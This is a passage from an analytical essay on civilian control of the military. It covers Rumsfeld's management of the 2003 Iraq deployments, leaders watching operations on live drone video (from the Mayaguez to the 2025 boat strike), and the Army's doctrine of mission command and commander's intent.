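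Distrust of commanders does not easily explain the exception for self-defense. An officer who wanted more strikes than Biden did could have described more of them as defense of Somali troops, so a suspicious president would have watched that category most closely, but Biden left it to commanders. A tradeoff between speed and political risk explains the exception better. Delay is most dangerous when troops are under attack, and a strike that saves them is easy to defend in public. A planned killing in a country where the United States is not openly at war can usually wait, and the president will have to answer for it.

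Fear of the voters does not explain the swings well, at least in its simplest form. Obama issued his rules four months into his second term, and Trump restored his own at the start of his second term. Neither could run again, yet their rules went in opposite directions. Obama's staff had reportedly hurried to write rules before the 2012 election in case Mitt Romney won, which suggests they wanted to restrain the next president as well as the officers. This did not work for long, because each president could cancel his predecessor's rules without asking Congress.

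## Controlling which forces are sent: Iraq, 2003

Besides approving targets, civilian leaders can decide which forces go to a war and in what order. Donald Rumsfeld, George W. Bush's defense secretary, did this in unusual detail for the invasion of Iraq, which began on March 20, 2003. He pressed the commanders to plan for fewer troops, then reviewed the deployment orders unit by unit. The invading army took Baghdad in three weeks, but it had too few trucks and military police and was too small to keep order afterwards.

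### How a deployment plan works

A division can't fight for long without other units to bring it fuel, guard its prisoners and repair its vehicles. Many of these are reserve units, which need weeks of notice. Planners keep everything in step with a master list, the time-phased force and deployment data, which gives every unit a place in the queue. Mann (2004), in *Making the Joint Planning and Execution Process more responsive*, a Naval War College paper, describes the steps:

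1. The combatant commander works out which forces and supplies the plan needs, and when.
2. The armed services name the actual units.
3. The commander checks the list and sends it to US Transportation Command, which books the aircraft and ships.
4. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs settles any shortages.

Once leaders approve the list, units leave in that order without further decisions unless someone stops the flow. But changing one unit's place can mean rescheduling many others.

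For Iraq, Central Command switched to separate requests for forces. The Joint Staff checked each request and turned it into a deployment order for Rumsfeld to sign. Time magazine described him at his stand-up desk nearly every day, working through Deployment Order No. 177, a series of 10- to 20-page documents specifying when and how battalions, carrier groups and fighter wings would go to the Gulf.

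For example, under the master list, an Army Reserve truck company that will haul supplies for the Marines is called up because leaders have approved the whole list, and its ship leaves in time for it to meet the Marines in Kuwait. Under the request system, the two units may be in different packages. An official who wants to limit troop numbers can easily see why the Marines must go, but the trucks seem like something he can add later. If he holds the trucks' package for two weeks, the company's call-up, training and ship are all delayed.

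The Army provided much of the Marines' long-distance transport, but its planners had been told to put those truck units in later deployment packages, so the Marines hired civilian trucks in Kuwait until the Army's arrived. The delays also affected combat units. The 101st Airborne Division unloaded its first ship in Kuwait less than 30 days after receiving its orders, but the orders came so late that its last units were still preparing when the attack began.

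### Why the automatic flow ended

Mann traces the switch to the military's own staffs. More than 118,000 people had already deployed, and the planners did not have time to write a new master list. The people who normally wrote it were busy carrying out earlier requests, so the Joint Staff recommended dropping it. General Peter Pace, the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called this "a conscious decision" because the list could no longer keep up with the commander's decisions.

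The journalist Bob Woodward's *Plan of Attack* (2004) gives Rumsfeld a larger part. By Woodward's account, General Tommy Franks, the head of Central Command, asked in late November 2002 for about 300,000 troops in one order. Rumsfeld broke it into smaller ones because diplomats were still at work in the United Nations, and a single huge order would have shown the world that Bush had decided on war. In a September 2003 conversation, transcribed in the Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Interview with Bob Woodward* (2004), Rumsfeld complained that Woodward's assertions about him at their previous meeting were "wrong a lot."

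The two accounts are compatible. The master list suits a government that has already decided what to do, and the Bush administration wanted to be able to decide late. A month before the invasion, Rumsfeld said that forces had been moving to the region in case diplomacy failed (*U.S., Allies Have 'Ample' Forces in Region to Handle Iraq*, 2003). Like Johnson's bombing steps, the buildup was partly a message, so its pace was a policy question. But Rumsfeld could have controlled that pace without reviewing individual battalions, by releasing the force in large blocks, each with its own trucks and military police.

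Some of the disruption had nothing to do with Rumsfeld. The 4th Infantry Division was supposed to attack from Turkey, and more than 40 ships carried its equipment and supplies there. The Turkish government refused to allow the attack, and Franks eventually sent the ships through the Suez Canal to Kuwait. That change would have forced planners to rewrite any deployment list.

### How the invasion force shrank

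The war plan Rumsfeld inherited would have sent up to 500,000 troops. Michael Gordon and Bernard Trainor report in *Cobra II* (2006) that he dismissed that number at a briefing in late 2001 and suggested 125,000 might be enough. Over the following year Franks kept bringing new versions, and Rumsfeld kept asking whether a smaller force could do the job and start sooner.

| Date | Troops | Origin of the figure |
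| --- | --- | --- |
| Before late 2001 | Up to 500,000 | The older plan |
| Late 2001 | 125,000 | Rumsfeld's suggestion, by Gordon and Trainor's account |
| December 2001 | 400,000 | Franks's first revision, by Woodward's account |
| 2001 | 250,000 at most | Rumsfeld's planning guidance |
| March 2003 | About 145,000 | Common estimate of the ground force that attacked |

*Riding the Hydra*, an Army War College study by Crane, Reilly and Lynch, reports the limit of 250,000 and dates it to October 2001. Woodward's account of the planning begins a month later, so the early sequence is uncertain.

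The war in Afghanistan had strengthened Rumsfeld's confidence. Some estimates had called for 60,000 troops there, but 110 CIA operatives and 316 special forces soldiers, working with Afghan allies, began the campaign that toppled the Taliban, according to *Post-9/11 Civil-Military Relations* (Sheppard and Groves, 2015). Woodward told PBS that Rumsfeld thought he could reinvent the war plan for Iraq.

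Rumsfeld sought second opinions, as would be expected of a leader who doubts officers' judgment. The Pentagon consulted Douglas Macgregor, an Army reformer whose ideas Rumsfeld had read. Macgregor told PBS that he burst out laughing when officials said the Army's chief of staff wanted at least 560,000 troops, because the active Army did not have that many. It had about 481,000 soldiers at the time. The 560,000 figure is secondhand, from Macgregor, who thought it ridiculous.

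Central Command's planners developed three ways to start the war. They could wait for the whole force to arrive, as in 1991, make a "running start" with a small force while the rest was on its way, or choose a hybrid that began with a larger force than the running start. The final plan fell between the running start and the hybrid. Most planners preferred the hybrid, but they thought a smaller start might surprise the Iraqis. Lieutenant General David McKiernan, who commanded the ground forces, persuaded Franks to raise the minimum starting force so that a Marine force and a full Army division could attack together.

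Rumsfeld pushed for a smaller force, but officers had their own reasons for accepting one. The military analyst Anthony Cordesman found that senior officers as well as Rumsfeld had challenged the old doctrine on force size, according to The Washington Times (2003). The invasion began before all the forces had arrived, so anything scheduled to arrive late would be missing during the fighting. This made the order of arrival much more important, and a mistake in it would do more harm than usual in a war where Rumsfeld closely controlled deployments.

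### General Shinseki's estimate

On February 25, 2003, General Eric Shinseki, the Army's chief of staff, told the Senate Armed Services Committee that occupying Iraq would take "several hundred thousand" troops. According to the report of the Iraq Inquiry, Britain's public inquiry into the war, the Pentagon publicly dismissed the estimate, and Paul Wolfowitz, the deputy defense secretary, told a House committee that it was "wildly off the mark" and that the number was closer to 100,000. He found it hard to imagine that keeping the peace would take more troops than winning the war.

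Soldiers can defeat an army by breaking it at a few points, but an occupier has to guard roads, ministries and neighborhoods everywhere at once. This was a familiar problem in Bosnia, where Shinseki had commanded peacekeepers. Before he left for Baghdad, Paul Bremer, who ran the occupation from May 2003, saw a draft report suggesting that a country of Iraq's size needed about 500,000 troops. He sent it to Rumsfeld and received no reply. Iraq had roughly 25 million people, so 500,000 troops would have been 20 for every 1,000. The 130,000 American troops there that November, a figure from DVIDS's *Predictability, Stability at Heart of Rotation Policy*, came to about 5 for every 1,000.

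Shinseki was answering a question from Congress, as the generals did in the 1967 hearings on Vietnam, so it is hard to call his testimony shirking. He retired in June 2003 at the end of his normal term, although officials had leaked his successor's name more than a year earlier. The common claim that Rumsfeld fired him for the testimony is false. But the public rebuke may still have shown other officers the consequences of speaking candidly.

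Shinseki's estimate also raised a problem that neither side addressed. Crane and colleagues report that about 190,500 of the Army's soldiers were already deployed or stationed abroad, including 120,250 in Europe and Korea. An occupation by several hundred thousand troops would have needed most of the Army, or a great many reservists, Marines and allies, perhaps for years. If Shinseki was right, it may have been sensible to find more allies first or not to invade. Bush had to make these decisions, and he could have made them better if his officials had examined the estimate instead of ridiculing it.

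### The 1st Cavalry Division stays home

In April 2003, soon after Baghdad fell, Franks told his commanders to prepare to cut the force in Iraq to about 30,000 by September. Around the same time, Rumsfeld cancelled the deployment of another 50,000 combat troops who were due to arrive soon. The 1st Cavalry Division was among the units that did not go that spring, though the Army had listed it in 2002 among the first to deploy. It went to Iraq in 2004.

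The decision shocked some commanders, including McKiernan, who had counted on the extra troops to secure the country. Lieutenant General Ricardo Sanchez, who soon took over in Iraq, blamed both General Franks's order and Rumsfeld's, writing that together they "created havoc throughout the forces."

Franks accepted the cancellation, but it is unclear how willingly. Thomas White, then secretary of the Army, later said that Rumsfeld had worn Franks down. White had reason to resent Rumsfeld, who fired him that same month. Still, his description fits how Rumsfeld worked on other matters. White told PBS that during the Pentagon's 2001 strategy review Rumsfeld had involved himself "right down to the sentences and the commas."

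### The fast advance

The smaller force did what Rumsfeld expected in the invasion. Because it attacked before the 4th Infantry Division had arrived, Iraq's army was still preparing for a larger attack. Speed also helped protect the southern oil fields. Troops reached them by March 23, and the Iraqis had damaged only nine wells, compared with the hundreds they set on fire in Kuwait in 1991. Iraqi oil workers contributed too, by shutting down the equipment safely before they left.

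Other causes of the quick victory had little to do with Rumsfeld's control of deployments. The Iraqi army was weak, American aircraft had patrolled much of the country for 12 years, and the Army had spent more than $500 million on bases and ports in Kuwait. The 3rd Infantry Division, which led the advance, used about as much training ammunition and fuel in four months in Kuwait as it would have used in two years of peacetime. A larger force would almost certainly have taken Baghdad too, though it might have started later.

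### The disordered logistics

Rumsfeld's method of control bears more directly on the supply problems. Support units fell back in the deployment queue, and the flow of forces never caught up with the campaign's needs. Mann reports that requests for forces quickly overwhelmed the Joint Staff team handling them, which had to ask Central Command to rank them by urgency. He judged that the requests had worked for the invasion but wasted scarce ships and aircraft, and might do harm in a longer operation.

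The force was particularly short of military police. Their brigade had planned to have eight to ten companies in place when the war began, but McKiernan's headquarters moved most of them toward the end of the deployment order to bring combat units in sooner, knowing the risk. The officer in charge of police for the 3rd Infantry Division had about half the support he should have had, and limited his platoons to handling prisoners. McKiernan made this choice himself, but with a smaller force and a less certain schedule than he wanted.

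The old system had not worked smoothly either. In Somalia in 1992, lower headquarters changed so many arrival dates that planners had to make hundreds of corrections by hand. In Kosovo, the Air Force diverted units to other bases, but the deployment system could not redirect their maintenance equipment. Franks told the Senate in July 2003 that deployment planning still belonged more to the Cold War. Planners would also have struggled to change the master list, so some of the disorder was unavoidable. Rumsfeld bears the most responsibility where his office made the decision to delay a unit. Without the drafts of the orders he changed, nobody can say how often that happened.

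### Too few troops for the occupation

The planners expected Iraqi units to surrender in large numbers, as they had in 1991. McKiernan's intelligence staff projected that his forces would capture half of the regular army's units. Most strategic intelligence assessments were consistent with this expectation, which strongly influenced the decision to limit the size of the force. Closer civilian monitoring would probably not have corrected the assumption, because the intelligence agencies, the generals and the civilians all shared it.

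Sheppard and Groves hold civilian and military leaders jointly responsible for invading without a proper plan for what came next, but they blame Rumsfeld more. They write that he disregarded the Joint Chiefs and preferred people who agreed with him, and that officers who pressed for more troops "were silenced." They add that senior officials chose not to consult the Army's existing plans for overthrowing Saddam Hussein. Bremer then disbanded the Iraqi army, which left weapons depots unguarded and gave the insurgency trained recruits.

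The cancelled deployment accounts for only part of the shortage. If the occupation needed 500,000 troops and had 130,000, another 50,000 would have closed about 14 percent of the gap. They might have mattered more than that figure suggests in the spring of 2003, when looting was widespread and few Iraqis had yet organized to resist.

Later events count somewhat in Rumsfeld's favor. In late 2003 the Pentagon planned to cut the force to about 105,000 by May 2004, but violence rose, and General John Abizaid, who had succeeded Franks, asked to keep about 20,000 troops longer. Rumsfeld told reporters in April that he had approved the request (CNN, 2004). In June, commanders were considering 15,000 to 25,000 more, but Abizaid had not yet asked for them, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Rumsfeld Asks Army to Consider Shorter Rotations*. On the public record, then, Rumsfeld gave Abizaid what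 he asked for. But the record doesn't show whether Abizaid felt free to ask or had learned from Shinseki's treatment to request only what Rumsfeld would approve.

### Proper control or harmful intrusion

Mackubin Owens wrote his Ashbrook Center defense of Rumsfeld in July 2003, before the insurgency had grown strong. He thought Rumsfeld was simply exercising civilian control over services that had become used to shirking in the 1990s. He counted as more shirking the leaks about the war plan, the attacks in the press when the advance slowed in its first week, and some criticism of the postwar plan. Officers believed Rumsfeld wanted "yes-men," and Owens warned that this was a recipe for disaster. He wanted Rumsfeld to question his officers as hard as Lincoln had, but to encourage them to argue back.

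Michael Desch drew nearly the opposite lesson in "Bush and the Generals," a 2007 *Foreign Affairs* essay. He argued that civilians should decide policy and strategy, and that officers should have wide freedom in carrying them out. By that standard, Rumsfeld interfered in matters the military understood better, and the early occupation suffered as a result.

Owens is right that Rumsfeld had the authority to set the size of the force. In Feaver's terms, he had the right to be wrong. Owens is less convincing when he treats criticism as shirking, since some critics of the postwar plan were correct. Desch is most convincing on the order of deployment, because officers knew far better than Rumsfeld which units depended on which trucks. He is less convincing on the total number of troops. The number an occupation needs depends partly on how the population will react, which is a political forecast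 as well as a military one, and senior officers disagreed about it. Shinseki, who gave the high estimate, commanded no troops in the war, while Franks, who did, planned to bring most of them home.

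## Watching operations on live video

Leaders can now follow an operation as it happens on live video. A drone sends its picture by satellite to several headquarters at once, and the people watching can often talk to the commander. By January 2004, according to StrategyPage's *Leadership* (2004), a commentary on military affairs, the White House and the Pentagon expected live drone video of critical events. Dozens of feeds could be running at a time, so someone had to choose which ones the president saw.

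Video now lets leaders monitor an operation with little more than their own time, and in Feaver's model civilians watch more closely when monitoring is easier. The harm to operations depends largely on whether the people watching also start giving orders.

### The long screwdriver

Officers call a distant superior's interference in tactical details the "long screwdriver," and they often give its length in miles. A Way with Words' *6,000-mile screwdriver*, an entry in an online slang dictionary, quotes an American general who told a Pentagon briefing in May 1999 that he would not apply one. By 2003 the retired admiral Arthur Cebrowski was calling it "proverbial," in a line quoted in A Way with Words' *three-thousand-mile screwdriver*. Miller, in *The 6,000 Mile Screwdriver is Getting Longer*, traces the complaint back at least to the Civil War, and Task & Purpose mentions a Prussian general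 who felt he had a "telegraph wire attached to his back."

Distant leaders can get in the way without giving any orders. In *The Political-Military Rivalry for Operational Control in U.S. Military Actions*, Matthews (1998), a retired Army colonel, describes a phone call during the Berlin crisis of 1961. General Clyde Eddleman, who commanded the US Army in Europe, tried to call his subordinate in Berlin. The operator told him that President Kennedy was on the line, and that Defense Secretary McNamara, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, and NATO's supreme commander were all waiting.

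Some of the best-known stories about civilian leaders directing troops from afar are false. In one, fighter pilots over Cambodia in 1975 heard Henry Kissinger's voice in their earphones. In another, Rumsfeld steered a boat into Beirut harbor by radio from the Pentagon in 1976. Matthews, who sympathizes with officers on this subject, found that neither happened. The colonel in charge of communications on the day of the Beirut evacuation wrote that he could connect the Pentagon only to the fleet's flagship, and that a deputy secretary used the link to chat with the admiral about the weather. Lamb (2020), in *The Micromanagement Myth and Mission Command*, argues that such exaggerations have made presidents reluctant to oversee operations at all.

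### What the picture leaves out

A drone's camera shows a small area in detail, and crews compare it to looking through a soda straw. If the crew widens the view to include the next street, the people in the first one appear as dots. The video usually has no sound. In October 2019 President Trump watched the raid in which the Islamic State's leader, Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, died, and told the public that al-Baghdadi had been whimpering and crying. Neither the defense secretary nor the chairman of the Joint Chiefs could say how he knew.

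People who do not know the place can also misread what they see. In February 2010, a drone crew in Nevada followed three vehicles through Uruzgan province in Afghanistan for hours and mistook the passengers for insurgents. The American officer on the ground had no video and relied on the crew's description. Helicopters attacked the vehicles, which were full of civilians, and killed at least 15 people. In *24/7*, based on 14 months of fieldwork among people involved in Air Force drone operations, Elish (2018) stresses how much human work goes into operating aircraft that the public thinks of as unmanned. Some of that work shapes what a leader sees on the feed, including the crew's choice of where to point the camera.

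Live video also doesn't show what the commander has been told. If the president in the earlier example sees her aircraft turn away from a rail yard, she may think the general is shirking again, when he has just learned that a passenger train is due.

Distant leaders had the same difficulty before there was video. During the evacuation of the American embassy in Saigon in April 1975, the White House decided how many helicopters could still fly. The embassy kept reporting that about 2,000 people were waiting, no matter how many had left, so Washington may have concluded that the crowd would never end. It restricted the remaining flights to Americans, which left 420 people in the courtyard. Six more flights could have carried them. Kissinger told one of the officers involved that he first learned about them from a television documentary 20 years later. Matthews thinks Kissinger should never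 have made the decision from Washington. The president did have to decide when the risk of fighting the North Vietnamese army had become too great, but he could have set a deadline and let the officers on the roof decide how to use the remaining time.

### Five operations

| Operation | What Washington could see or hear | Intervention from above | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Mayaguez*, 1975 | Pilots' reports, relayed by radio | White House orders to sink boats and later to stop the assault | Crew freed, 41 Americans dead |
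| Iran rescue, 1980 | Spoken reports, relayed through the chain of command | None on tactics | Mission abandoned, 8 Americans dead |
| Mogadishu, 1993 | Reports only (the commander in the city had live video) | Defense secretary had refused armored vehicles | 18 Americans dead |
| Takur Ghar, 2002 | Several military headquarters had drone video | Senior officers farther away took control | 7 Americans dead |
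| Bin Laden raid, 2011 | Drone video from above and the commander's commentary | None during the raid | Bin Laden dead, no American deaths |

In May 1975 Cambodian forces seized an American cargo ship, the *Mayaguez*, and took its crew to an island. President Ford feared the Cambodians would move the crew to the mainland, so the White House ordered aircraft to sink anything leaving the island. When a fishing boat left the next morning, Defense Secretary James Schlesinger stalled on sinking it, and the crew turned out to be aboard. A day later the crew was safe, and Ford ordered an end to the fighting while Marines were pinned down on the island's beach. Turning back the second wave of Marines would have forced the first to leave under fire without cover. Officers protested, and someone in the chain of command countermanded the order.

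Both of Ford's orders had sensible aims but did not account for where people were at that moment. Matthews credits the people who evaded the orders with averting disaster, but adds that no system should rely on subordinates defying a president. Feaver would presumably want them to protest and wait for an answer, which is hard to do when a pilot is aiming at a boat.

President Carter went to the other extreme in April 1980, when he told the commanders of the mission to free American hostages in Iran that he would not interfere, and kept his word. The plan needed six working helicopters at a desert landing site, and only five of the eight that set out were usable. Colonel Charles Beckwith, who led the assault force, recommended calling off the mission, and Carter agreed. A helicopter then hit a transport plane as the force was leaving. *Rough Men Standing Ready*, in the Los Angeles Review of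 Books, discusses a book in which the historian Mark Moyar blames hurried preparation, with borrowed Marine pilots, Navy aircraft and only two spare helicopters. Live video would not have helped Carter that night, though harder questions about spare helicopters a month earlier might have.

In Mogadishu in October 1993, Major General William Garrison watched live video from aircraft while his troops fought to reach two crashed helicopters. The journalist Mark Bowden described how the crew of a surveillance plane, who had the best view, tried to guide a convoy through the streets. Their directions had to pass through Garrison's headquarters before reaching the drivers, and the trucks had often passed the turn by the time the directions arrived.

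Washington's part in Mogadishu came before the battle. Defense Secretary Les Aspin had refused the local commander's request for four tanks and 14 armored fighting vehicles, which Matthews treats as civilian meddling in tactics. Lamb counts Somalia as a clear case of too little oversight that people later misread as micromanagement. Both can be right, since Aspin overruled an officer on a request for vehicles, while the administration let a relief mission turn into a manhunt without properly reviewing the change.

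The battle on Takur Ghar, a mountain in Afghanistan, is better evidence against directing operations from far away. On March 4, 2002, a Navy SEAL fell from a helicopter under fire at the summit. His team went back for him, lost another man, John Chapman, and withdrew. A helicopter carrying Army Rangers then flew to the same summit because nobody had managed to tell them that the SEALs had left, and enemy fire brought it down. The journalist Sean Naylor later argued that headquarters farther away had taken control from a nearer officer who knew the ground better. Those headquarters had drone video, but it didn't show them what the Rangers had been told. More than a decade later, Air Force analysts studied the video again and concluded that Chapman had still been alive when the team withdrew and had gone on fighting alone.

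During the raid on Osama bin Laden's house in Pakistan in May 2011, Obama watched from the White House while Admiral William McRaven commanded from Afghanistan. When one helicopter crashed in the first minutes, McRaven turned to his backup plan, and Obama did not interrupt. Leon Panetta, the director of the CIA, said that for the 20 to 25 minutes the troops were inside the house, the people watching did not really know what was happening. Obama had intervened during the planning, when he told McRaven to bring enough troops to fight their way out if Pakistani forces arrived. That decision concerned the risk of a clash with another government, and he made it while there was still time to find more helicopters.

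Five operations are too few to show how live video affects results, because the weather, the enemy and the quality of the plans differed too much between them.

### The boat strike of September 2, 2025

The first American strike on a suspected drug boat hit a vessel in the Caribbean with 11 people aboard. Nine died, and the other two climbed onto the wreckage. Admiral Bradley, who was in charge at Fort Bragg in North Carolina, consulted his command's top lawyer, according to *U.S. Military Killed Boat Strike Survivors for Not Surrendering Correctly* (Turse, 2025). About 45 minutes after the first missile, he ordered a second, which killed the two men, and two more missiles followed.

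The day after the strike, Defense Secretary Hegseth told Fox News that he had watched it live. In late November, the Washington Post reported that he had ordered the force to kill everybody aboard. Air Force Times (2025) reported that Hegseth then said he had watched only the first strike, left for another meeting and learned of the second a couple of hours later. He told reporters that he "did not personally see survivors" because of the fire and smoke. His two accounts of what he watched are compatible, but anyone who heard only the first would have assumed that he saw both strikes. Trump said that neither he nor Hegseth had known about the second strike, and that he would not have wanted one. Hegseth called the second strike "the correct decision" in remarks broadcast by PBS.

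It is also unclear what Hegseth ordered beforehand. Five officials told the New York Times that he had ordered a strike but had not said what to do about survivors. If they are right, Bradley had to decide that himself, and Hegseth had no earlier instruction of his own to check the decision against.

People who saw the video disagree about what it shows. One person told Reuters that it follows the two men for about an hour as they try to turn the boat over, according to TRT World's *Secret US strike footage shows suspected drug boat survivors killed in Caribbean*. Other officials reportedly told the Wall Street Journal that the survivors became visible on the live feed only after an hour, which would support Hegseth. This second claim comes from a repost on Newswav, so it deserves less weight. Representative Jim Himes, a Democrat who saw the video in a closed briefing, called it one of the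 most troubling things he had ever seen. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, said he saw two men trying to save their drugs and "stay in the fight." Sources told Turse that the men were waving for help or trying to surrender, but a US official said Bradley did not see a "two-arm surrender."

Hegseth watched the missile strike he had already approved but missed the 45 minutes in which a new decision came up. If he had stayed, he could have heard Bradley's reasoning and objected, although he says Bradley had complete authority. It would also have been harder to say later that the decision was Bradley's alone.

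Video from above could not show who was on these boats either. *Top Pentagon Official Admits Boat Strike May Have Killed Victims* (Turse, 2026) reported that a strike might have killed victims of human trafficking. Two months later, a Pentagon report claimed that the boat strikes had killed no civilians, according to *Total Whitewash* (Turse, 2026).

Presidents have continued to watch operations live. In January 2026, Trump watched from his house in Florida as American forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, and he later compared it to watching a television show.

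### The tactical general

Peter Singer, a specialist on military robots (not the philosopher), wrote the best-known criticism of leaders who act on what they see on live video. In a 2009 essay on "tactical generals," he described a four-star general who watched drone video of a compound for two hours, ordered the strike himself and chose the size of the bomb. Singer's phrase reverses an older one, "strategic corporal," which refers to a junior soldier whose actions can affect a whole war.

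Singer thought that generals who do this neglect the strategy that only they can set. Their subordinates also get less practice at making decisions, which they will need when they become generals. Cameron and colleagues described a similar loss among civilian officials. Singer's evidence is mostly anecdotal, though, and his general may have been right about the compound. A strike that killed a houseful of civilians could have hurt the whole campaign, and the general would have had to answer for it. His choosing the bomb is much harder to defend, because that is the job of pilots and weapons specialists.

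Live video can also push decisions up the chain of command and slow them down. *Law and War in the Virtual Era* (2009) recounts an attempt early in the Afghan war to attack a convoy that a CIA drone was following. The decision went to the head of Central Command, who consulted his lawyers, and the attack did not happen. Rumsfeld was reportedly furious, though he later denied that the lawyers were to blame.

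The usual reply to Singer is that a leader can learn a great deal by watching without giving orders, with little harm to operations. The military historian Martin van Creveld used the term "directed telescope" for a commander's own means of looking at any part of the force without relying on the reports that subordinates choose to send. *Auftragstaktik for Whole Foods*, a post on the strategy blog Slightly East of New, claims that leaders can't delegate well without one. Schwarzkopf would have benefited from a directed telescope in 1991, when he misjudged how far his strongest corps had advanced.

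Sharing information can also protect a commander's freedom. According to Lamb, Admiral Joseph Metcalf, who commanded the invasion of Grenada in 1983, kept reports flowing to Washington so that he could go on making his own decisions. Civilians may also choose not to intervene even when they have a better view of an operation. *Principals with Agency* (2022), a study of disputes over special operations, cyber operations and nuclear forces, found that how much civilians know does not fully explain when they defer to the military.

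Even silent watching interferes somewhat with operations, because the people being watched know about it. During the Kosovo war General Jumper described a young pilot who knew that the video of his bomb would be "graded" within an hour of landing by Jumper, Clark and probably the president. Such a pilot may take more care over civilians or pass up a legitimate attack that would look bad. A commander who knows that the defense secretary is watching may also mistake the secretary's silence for approval when the secretary has not noticed a problem.

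### Bargaining over resources instead

Coletta and Feaver expected closely watched officers to bargain over the resources a president commits, and their comparison of limited uses of force from different technological eras supported this. The bargaining is tacit, because nobody says that autonomy is at stake. An officer who asks for a large force may want room to make decisions alone, may be trying to discourage the president from acting, or may honestly think the mission needs it.

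The claim is plausible but hard to confirm by comparing presidents from different eras, because they also faced different enemies and different laws. Generals may have bargained this way before drone video, if Scowcroft was right to be suspicious of Schwarzkopf's first ground plan in 1990. The bin Laden raid does not fit the claim well either, since the president asked for more in that case.

Chávez and Gannon treat a politically weak president's preference for missiles and drones as part of the same bargain. A general who asks for three divisions to protect his freedom of action may therefore get none, because the president would rather order a drone strike.

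### Keeping watching from becoming directing

Officers sometimes prevent civilian leaders from calling the troops during an operation. In August 1976, after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers who were trimming a tree in the demilitarized zone, General Richard Stilwell sent a large force to cut the tree down. He wanted no calls from Washington to reach the troops, so his communications officer told the Pentagon that their equipment was incompatible. One of the questions he avoided was how old the tree was. The operation succeeded, but it depended on deceiving the people Stilwell answered to. The story comes from Major General John Singlaub's memoir, which is also the source of the false story about Kissinger's voice.

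Leaders do better to tell the commander before the video starts which choices they reserve, such as crossing a border, and which events should bring the commander back for instructions. The Iran plan set a minimum of six helicopters in advance, so nobody had to choose one during the mission. Leaders should also speak only to the commander, as Obama did with McRaven. An aide can hold back questions that can wait until the next day.

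Lamb says that during an operation, leaders should overrule a subordinate only when their wider responsibilities let them see a danger that the subordinate cannot, not because the scene reminds them of their own past. He also tells officers not to mistake a request for information for an attempt at control. His rule on overruling is sound, but leaders can easily believe that any strong feeling comes from their wider view. It helps to make them name the fact that the commander lacks, such as a negotiation in progress.

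Officers can also earn less interference from the civilians who watch them. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the Navy planned to fire a shot across the bow of any ship that refused to stop, and then one into its rudder. Civilians who feared a nuclear war supervised the blockade ship by ship. Matthews blames much of this supervision on the military's political naivety, and thinks that presidents leave commanders alone when they trust them to understand the operation's purpose.

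Restraint can also go too far. In 2017 Trump's national security adviser, H. R. McMaster, said that the White House was "getting out of the tactical business," which Just Security compared to Clinton's later description of the Somalia mission. Lamb's rule would have let Hegseth speak up if he had stayed to watch the two men on the wreckage, because whether the United States kills shipwrecked people is a question of law and policy. A defense secretary who sees that question arise on a screen should say something.

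## Delegating by stating the intent

A leader who watches an operation without giving orders depends on the commander already knowing what the leader would want. Armies address this with mission command, in which superiors state a task's purpose and limits and subordinates decide how to do it. The method developed among officers who mostly wanted the same result, so it is better suited to poor information than to disagreement about aims.

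### What the order states

The main American manual is the U.S. Army's *Mission Command* (2019). Under it, a commander gives each unit a task, the reason for it, and the few instructions that keep units out of each other's way. The commander also provides the troops, equipment, information and time the task requires, but leaves routine matters out of the order and does not prescribe a method.

The most important part of the order is the commander's intent, a short paragraph that commanders write themselves and deliver in person if they can. It gives the purpose of the operation, the key tasks for the whole force, and the end state, meaning the conditions the commander wants when the operation is over. Soldiers two levels down should be able to remember it so they can keep working toward it if the plan fails.

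Commanders also reserve some decisions for themselves. They can hand over authority but not responsibility, so they still answer for what their subordinates do and have a duty to check on them.

### One order written twice

Suppose a brigade will attack a town at dawn. Enemy reserves could reach the town over a bridge to the east, and a battalion commander is sending a company there overnight to stop them. A detailed order might read:

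> Leave at 0100 by the mill road. Put one platoon on the hill and two in the orchard west of the bridge. Open fire when the first vehicle is halfway across. Do not destroy the bridge. Report every 30 minutes. Stay in position until I tell you to move.

The same commander could instead write:

> The brigade attacks the town at dawn. Keep enemy reserves from reaching it from the east before noon, so that the brigade fights only the troops already there. By noon I want the town in our hands, the reserves still east of the river, and the bridge fit for our trucks. Ask me before you destroy the bridge. If you can't reach me and can't both stop the reserves and save the bridge, stop the reserves. Do not cross the river. You have an engineer platoon, and artillery until noon. Tell me at once if you doubt you can hold until noon.

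Suppose a captain is ordered to hold a bridge, and the enemy trucks turn away from it toward a ford two miles south. If the order says only to hold the bridge, he can obey it while the enemy reserves drive into town. If it also says that the purpose is to keep the reserves out of town, he knows that the ford now matters more than the bridge, so he sends two platoons there and reports the move.

The second order was harder to write, because the battalion commander had to decide beforehand whether the bridge or the delay mattered more. It also carried a risk, since friendly artillery might fire on the ford before the captain's report arrived.

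Leaving out the end state causes a different problem. In 1991, Schwarzkopf knew he had to free Kuwait but had little guidance on what the ceasefire should achieve.

### When a subordinate may depart from the order

Subordinates follow the order until events make it unsuitable. If there is time, they report the change and recommend a response, which lets the commander adjust the other units. If they can't reach the commander, or an opportunity will pass before an answer comes, the Army requires them to act. They should first consider whether the benefit outweighs the risk of disrupting coordination with other units, and whether the action serves the higher commander's intent. If they are unsure whether to ask or act, they should act, as long as they stay within that intent.

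As far as possible, subordinates report what they are about to do and then do it unless the commander forbids it. This is close to Aghion and Tirole's contingent delegation. The arrangement works only if someone reads the report in time to object.

None of this excuses an officer who rejects the purpose itself. MacArthur wanted a wider war than Truman did, so he was not showing initiative in this sense. Other cases are harder to judge, because an officer who prefers a different war can also claim to be serving the intent.

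### From Prussia to the US Army

After Napoleon defeated Prussia at Jena in 1806, Prussian reformers looked for a better way to command large armies spread over long distances. They saw that commanders in the field often understood a battle better than the general staff did. Helmuth von Moltke, who became chief of that staff in 1857, thought no plan was reliable much beyond the first clash with the enemy's main force. He wanted superiors to issue only essential orders, and warned that a commander who keeps intervening takes over other people's work and ends up with more than he can do. The German army wrote the approach into its regulations in 1888 as *Auftragstaktik*, or mission tactics.

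Initiative could also go wrong. In August 1870 a Prussian division commander attacked French troops at Spicheren without orders, believing he had caught a rearguard. Other units hurried to join him. The Prussians won but suffered heavy losses, and the battle upset Moltke's plan to trap the French army.

American commanders sometimes delegated this way without having a name for it. In April 1864 General Ulysses Grant told General William Sherman to break up the Confederate army facing him and damage the enemy's resources, but let Sherman decide how. Grant asked to see the plan as early as possible, and Sherman sent it within a week. This is a good example of non-intrusive monitoring because Grant could check that Sherman had understood the purpose without rewriting the plan.

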